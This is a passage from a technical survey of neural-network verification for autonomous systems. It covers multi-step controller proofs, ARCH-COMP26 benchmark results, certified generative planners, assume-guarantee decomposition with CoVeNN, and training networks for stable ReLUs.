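Unrolling also partly reverses the generator's reduction in the number of inputs. Each step needs its own latent variables, since the scene can change between pictures. The taxiing query has 4 inputs for one step, 6 for two and would have 22 for ten. Using the same latent variables at every step would stop this growth, but the proof would then cover only runs in which the scene features they represent never change.

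The second system was a car that had to brake before hitting a stopped vehicle. Its images had 32 × 32 pixels, and its generator had four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. One version used convolutional networks, and the other added attention layers like those in transformers. These networks were too large for exact analysis, but the car's equations of motion are linear, so alpha-beta-CROWN could treat the equations as an extra layer. The grid divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells. The table gives the number of starting cells that each method proved safe.

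| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | One step | Two joined | Three joined | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

At 20 decisions per second, the one-step method proved nothing, not even for a car that was almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. The cause is the grid, whose cells are 0.6 metres long. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres per step, which can take it into the next cell, and the method then counts that whole cell as reachable. In the analysis, the car therefore moves 0.6 metres closer at every step, 40 times its real speed, and reaches the obstacle in about five seconds.

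Slower control helps because the car moves further between visits to the grid. Driving got slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation at 5 decisions per second, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. This approach makes verification easier by changing the system, which the car's builder may not accept.

Joining steps added far less time here than in the taxiing system. Going from one step to three raised the total from 125 hours to 374 for the convolutional controller, and from 2,631 to 3,609 for the transformer. These totals are rough because Cai and colleagues ran the work on machines of different speeds. They found more than three steps impractical and warn that the time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables, because the grid has to cover all of them.

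### Fifty steps with a small controller

The chains are much longer in the 2026 ARCH competition, a friendly comparison of verification tools for controlled systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks in which a neural network steers a system of differential equations. None of the benchmarks includes images or a generator. The controllers have at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons.

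Most of these tools describe the state at each step by a formula in the starting values, plus an error term, instead of putting a box around the state after each step or joining all the steps into one query. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the formula after two steps is 0.72 times the starting value, so no precision is lost. But ReLUs and nonlinear motion add error at each step, and if the error grows too large, the tools split the initial box and start again.

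The table shows the times for successful proofs. The number of initial boxes is in parentheses where Sasaki and colleagues report a uniform split.

| System | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | undecided | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
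| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s (640) | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems. Because of this difference, immrax found a violation on the single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the property.

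The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so a single query covering all 50 steps would contain 9,600 neurons plus the equations of motion. CORA took only 33 seconds because it never builds that query. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN to controlled systems, split the initial positions and speeds into 1,024 boxes and took over a hundred times as long. CROWN-Reach was faster on the navigation task with standard training, so the way a tool represents the state seems to suit some systems better than others.

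The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task and differ only in training. CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times as fast as the other. In a long chain, a controller that responds less sharply to small changes in the state passes on less error at every step.

One of the hardest benchmarks is a cart that balances a pole, and the organisers attribute its difficulty to repeated interaction between network and state. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. No tool proved the full version. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states. Spacecraft docking also remained unsolved, though Sasaki and colleagues attribute that to its nonlinear safety condition. The tools solved essentially the same instances as in 2025.

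### Planners that generate the whole route

A generative planner outputs all the positions along a route at once, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat a control loop. The planner is the generator, and the property applies to the route. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) expresses requirements such as "always keep this far from the walls" or "eventually reach the goal" as a logical formula, then converts the formula into extra layers that output 1 if the route satisfies it and 0 if not.

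They don't try to prove that every latent vector gives a safe route, which would be false. The unmodified planners produced acceptable routes only 8% to 47% of the time in the four tests with adversarial networks. Instead, the method looks for parts of the latent space where a proof succeeds:

1. Start from a random latent vector and adjust it by gradient steps until its route satisfies the formula comfortably.
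2. Put a box of ±0.01 around it and bound the output of the whole chain.
3. If the bounds prove the formula, widen the box by 0.005 in each direction and try again.
4. Keep the largest proved box, repeat from other starting vectors, and let the planner draw latent vectors only from the proved boxes.

Every route from the restricted planner is then safe by construction. Generating 200 valid routes took about half a second, compared with 20 minutes for a method that adjusts each latent vector separately and still failed up to 28% of the time. The guarantee applies to one fixed starting position, and a new position needs new boxes. The restricted planner also cannot generate any safe routes outside the boxes.

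Finding the boxes took much longer. Giacomarra and colleagues bounded the chain with CROWN because interval bounds were too loose to be useful. Each round of verification took about two minutes for an adversarial network and about two hours for a diffusion model.

A diffusion model adds depth to the chain without reducing the input dimension. It starts from random noise and applies a denoising network repeatedly, so each denoising step lengthens the chain. Giacomarra and colleagues used only six steps and removed the randomness between them to make verification feasible. The noise must also have as many numbers as the finished route. For a drone flying over a city, with three coordinates at each of 30 time steps, that means 90 latent variables. Giacomarra and colleagues verified an adversarial network on this task but could not run the experiment with a diffusion model.

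## Dividing or shrinking a stacked query

Joining several networks or time steps into one query preserves the dependence between them, but the query can become too large to solve. A user can divide the query at some layer and prove each part separately, which loses some of the dependence between the parts. Another option is to shrink the specification network so that it is easier to verify, but this changes the property being verified.

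### A guarantee at the interface

Suppose network N₁ feeds network N₂, A is the input region, and G is the property of the final output. The user picks a set I of interface values and proves two claims:

```
for every x in A, N₁(x) is in I
for every v in I, N₂(v) satisfies G
```

Together, these claims prove that N₂(N₁(x)) satisfies G for every x in A. This is the assume-guarantee rule, in which the set I is a guarantee about N₁'s outputs and an assumption about N₂'s inputs. Each claim is an ordinary query about a single network.

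In the series example, N₁ computes y from two inputs between 0 and 1, N₂ computes w = ReLU(y − 2.2), and G is w = 0. Let I contain every y up to some limit c. If c is below 2, the claim about N₁ is false, because y reaches 2. If c is above 2.2, the claim about N₂ is false. Any c from 2 to 2.2 completes the proof, with one split in N₁ and none in N₂.

If two networks each have 30 unstable ReLUs, dividing the query by network reduces the worst case from 2⁶⁰ cases to 2³⁰ + 2³⁰, or about two billion. The verifier also needs less memory because it handles one network at a time.

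However, this approach cannot prove some true properties. I has to be simple enough for a verifier to accept as an input region, so it is usually a box. In the earlier example with p = x, q = 1 − x and ReLU(p + q − 1.5), no box works unless the verifier splits the input first. If it splits x at 0.5, each half gives a box in which p + q is at most 1.5, and both proofs succeed.

Dividing also makes counterexamples less useful. If N₂ violates G at some point of I, N₁ may never output that point. A complete verifier therefore becomes incomplete when applied to the parts separately.

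Engineers use the same rule for systems in which only some parts are networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies choosing the assumption as the main difficulty. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), the user derives a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system. The tool Vehicle translates this specification into queries for Marabou and into code for a proof assistant, which handles the rest of the system. A person can write such a specification when the network's outputs have a physical meaning, such as a steering angle. Hidden neurons rarely have a physical meaning, so an algorithm has to find the set.

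### Finding the interface set

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate this with a tool called CoVeNN, which runs on top of an existing verifier:

1. Cut the network into parts. CoVeNN prefers cuts between layers, where few values pass through, and late in the network. It also makes each part as large as the verifier can handle.
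2. Compute a box around the outputs of each part, starting from the previous part's box. If the final bounds prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, use gradient search to find the smallest and largest values that each interface neuron actually takes. These form an inner box, which is probably slightly too small.
4. For the neurons with the widest ranges, choose candidate limits between the inner box and the computed one.
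5. Ask the verifier to prove the candidates. If it can only prove a weaker limit, use that instead.
6. Check the last part again with the tighter box, and repeat for up to four rounds.

The search in step 3 can miss extreme values without making the result wrong, because step 5 keeps only limits that the verifier has proved.

In the series example, linear bounds give y ≤ 2.5, which is too loose for N₂, and the search finds y = 2. A limit one third of the way from 2 to 2.5 is about 2.17. The verifier proves this limit by splitting ReLU(x₁ − x₂), after which N₂ needs no split.

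Duong and colleagues give an example of a candidate that is too tight. Two interface neurons have computed limits of ±5 and ±10, and the search finds values up to ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN then tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove those limits, but it does prove ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second part.

### Networks with up to a million neurons

The experiments used seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, a one-hour limit per property and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Four networks were image classifiers built from residual blocks, small groups of layers with a shortcut around them. The other three were autoencoders, which come closest to a stacked query because an encoder feeds a decoder. The autoencoder properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original image when the input changes slightly.

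The table gives the number of properties proved. CoVeNN ran here with NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the 2026 competition according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN | CoVeNN, steps 1–2 only | NeuralSAT alone | alpha-beta-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
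| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

Much of the gain comes from saving memory. In a separate test on the classifiers, both ordinary verifiers finished every query on networks with up to nine blocks and ran out of memory at twelve. Running them on a CPU instead didn't help, because either computing a single round of bounds took over 30 minutes or the operating system stopped the run.

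CoVeNN did not divide the six-block classifier, and it proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT alone. These results are therefore weak evidence of how many proofs a user would lose by dividing a query that already fits in memory. No verifier found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, and 42 remained undecided.

Refining the boxes mattered most for the autoencoders, which took two to three rounds on average. On the deep autoencoder, CoVeNN was still refining when time ran out on 15 of the 20 properties. With alpha-beta-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total fell from 95 to 59. Duong and colleagues attribute this drop at least partly to a decoder layer type that several of alpha-beta-CROWN's optimisations did not support.

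*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* also varies how many neurons CoVeNN tightens in each round. CoVeNN completed 83 proofs when it tightened 64 neurons per round and 95 when it tightened 128. With 256, it completed at most 92, because proving each limit takes time.

This could be a problem for a generator that feeds an image classifier, because the interface can have thousands of pixels and tightening the bounds on 128 of them may change little. Dividing the query inside the classifier, after it has reduced the image to fewer numbers, may work better than dividing it where the networks meet.

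### Dividing a side-by-side query

In the stop-sign query, neither network receives the other's output, so there is no interface to cut. To divide this query, the user needs a set S of images for which two claims hold:

```
every image with g(x) = "yes" is in S
for every image in S, f(x) = "decelerate"
```

Each claim involves only one network, but S must include every image on which the detector outputs "yes" and exclude every image on which the driving network fails to brake. In the brightness example, the detector outputs "yes" above 0.6 and the driving network fails to brake below 0.4, so S can be x ≥ 0.5. For camera images, finding S could be almost as hard as describing stop signs in pixels.

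A verifier can choose S automatically by deriving the linear constraint a·x + c ≥ 0 from its bounds on the detector. If the driving network brakes on every image that satisfies the constraint, the query divides completely. Otherwise, the constraint only narrows the search.

### Sharing layers with the checked network

A side-by-side query has a common interface if both networks take the same hidden layer as input. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used such an interface in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, for a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They trained small detectors for conditions such as "the road bends right", and gave each detector the values of a late layer of the driving network instead of the image. The query then contained only the detector and the driving network's last few layers.

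The verifier still needs limits on the shared layer. Limits that cover every possible image can be too loose to prove anything, so Cheng and colleagues used each neuron's smallest and largest values on images from a stretch of German motorway. The proof therefore holds only while the values stay within those limits. Nobody has proved in advance that they will, so a monitor checks them while the car drives and warns if one leaves its range. A box, which gives each neuron its own separate range, was often still too loose. Adding limits on the difference between neighbouring neurons kept some of the dependence between neurons that a box loses.

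With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there. The detector for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the late layers had already discarded information not needed for steering, which a detector sharing those layers can't recover.

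Shared layers also make the two networks more likely to fail on the same images. Once the stop-sign rule is proved, the car can fail to brake only at signs that the detector misses. If the detector misses a fraction m of real signs, and the driving network fails to brake at a fraction q of those, then the car fails to brake at a fraction mq of all real signs.

If m is 2%, the car fails at 1 sign in 1,000 when q is 5% and at 18 in 1,000 when q is 90%. Sharing layers probably raises q, since neither network can respond to a sign that the shared layers fail to represent. This is a good reason to keep the two networks' data and architectures separate, as Xie and colleagues advise.

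One argument for sharing layers is that even an independent detector gives no protection on the signs it misses, and mq can't exceed m whether or not layers are shared. A tester can also estimate m and q from labelled photographs, at least for the kinds of signs they include. Cheng and colleagues account for missed cases in their statistical guarantee, but they did not measure how often both networks failed on the same image, so how much sharing raises q is unknown. Sharing fewer layers should keep q lower, but it also shrinks the query less.

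### Distilling a network into a smaller one

In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied distillation to DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Each property required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when the image changed slightly. The last column gives the mean squared difference between each version's output and the original's.

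| Version | Neurons | Time per property | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 20,000 s, undecided | 0 |
| Some layers removed | 74,045 | 5,000 s | 0.008 |
| Most neurons removed | 161 | 30 s | 0.062 |

Removing about 10% of the neurons and several layers cut the time by three quarters. The original network's squared error on the driving data was 0.008. Distillation took about 11 hours per network on average.

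Shrinking a network doesn't always make it small enough to verify. DroNet, which steers a drone, has 475,000 neurons. Shriver and colleagues removed most of its layers and shrank its input from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, but the verifier Planet still ran out of time or memory on 17 of 20 properties.

These were checked networks, so the proofs apply only if the manufacturer deploys the smaller version. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* makes the same objection to training methods that increase stability. A specification network usually avoids this problem, because it never has to run in the car and the user can design it purely for verification. But Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply reference specification networks, and then the problem would return, because a distilled copy would not be the regulator's detector.

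### Pruning and training for stable ReLUs

A user can also make a network easier to analyse while keeping its overall architecture. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) added several changes one after another to a handwritten-digit classifier. The queries allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, and a mixed-integer solver had 120 seconds per image. The first row instead used a one-hour limit and only 100 images.

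| Training | Accuracy | Images proved | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + ReLUs that rarely switch removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The method in the fourth row replaces a ReLU with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and passes its input through unchanged if it is off for fewer than 10%. The method in the last row adds a penalty of −tanh(1 + lu) for each ReLU, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on its input. The product lu is negative when the ReLU is unstable, so training pushes both limits to the same side of zero. With a stronger penalty, the classifier had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as without the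 penalty and took one sixty-fifth of the time to verify, but its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

Small weights and pruning produced most of the improvement in the table, cutting the solving time from most of an hour to a few seconds. The stability penalty, added in the last row, reduced it by a further factor of about 13.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, found that this penalty worked poorly on a larger digit network with 1.9 million weights. For each training image, their method searches for the nearby image that most changes the neurons' behaviour, then trains the network to respond similarly to both, without computing bounds during training. They verified the results using alpha-beta-CROWN with a 120-second time limit.

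| Largest change per pixel | Training method | Stable ReLUs | Images proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Xiao and colleagues | 48.4% | 86.0% | 20.6 s |
| 0.1 | Liu and colleagues | 92.1% | 96.6% | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 | Xiao and colleagues | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113.1 s |
| 0.2 | Liu and colleagues | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68.4 s |
| 0.3 | Xiao and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 108.3 s |
| 0.3 | Liu and colleagues | 52.5% | 0.0% | 107.7 s |

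Accuracy was 99.3% with the older method and 99.0% with the newer one. Using both in turn raised the share of images proved at 0.2 to 88.5%, with 98.8% accuracy. At 0.3, the newer method alone made half of the ReLUs stable but still gave no proofs, so the remaining unstable ReLUs were enough to exhaust the time limit.

These classifiers needed stable ReLUs only in a small region around each image. If all of a stop-sign detector's ReLUs were stable over every possible image, its scores would be linear functions of the pixels, and such functions could hardly recognise stop signs in different positions and sizes. A useful detector therefore needs some unstable ReLUs.

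Stability training seems better suited to queries that start from a generator with few latent variables. The verifier can split the latent region into small boxes, and a network that is stable near each input will have few unstable ReLUs in each box.

### When an easier detector is less accurate

A proof about a smaller or more regular detector takes less time, but the detector may miss more signs, and the proof then covers fewer of the situations the user cares about. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the stability penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it raised the share of images proved from 7.1% to 20.3% but lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%.

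The loss depends on the training method as well as the task. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues list a certified training method that reached 54.2% accuracy, with 35.2% of images proved robust to slightly smaller changes. But these experiments all use ordinary classifiers, so they don't measure how many stop signs an easily verified detector would miss.

Lowering the score at which the detector outputs "yes" can reduce the number of missed signs. The extra false alarms only add images on which the car must brake, so they don't weaken the guarantee. But they make the property stricter, so it may become false or harder to prove.

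With a suitable threshold, a proof about the small detector also covers the large one. Let s be the large detector's "yes" score minus its "no" score, and s′ the same quantity for the small detector. The user proves two claims:

```
for every image, s and s′ differ by at most δ
for every image with s′ ≥ −δ, f(x) = "decelerate"
```

If the large detector outputs "yes" on an image, then s ≥ 0, so s′ ≥ −δ by the first claim and the car brakes by the second. The large detector appears only in the first claim and the driving network only in the second. If the small detector is a pruned copy of the large one, differential verification can help with the first claim. If δ is large, the second claim requires braking on many images without a stop sign and will probably be false.

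Elboher, Isac and colleagues, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, use a similar two-part argument for the network under verification. They prove that a simplified network satisfies the property, then prove that the simplification is sound. The full 2025 paper, which has the same title, uses CORA to simplify the network and Marabou to produce the proofs. Applying this to a detector would require a simplification that never turns a "yes" into a "no", since each such change would leave an image outside the proof.
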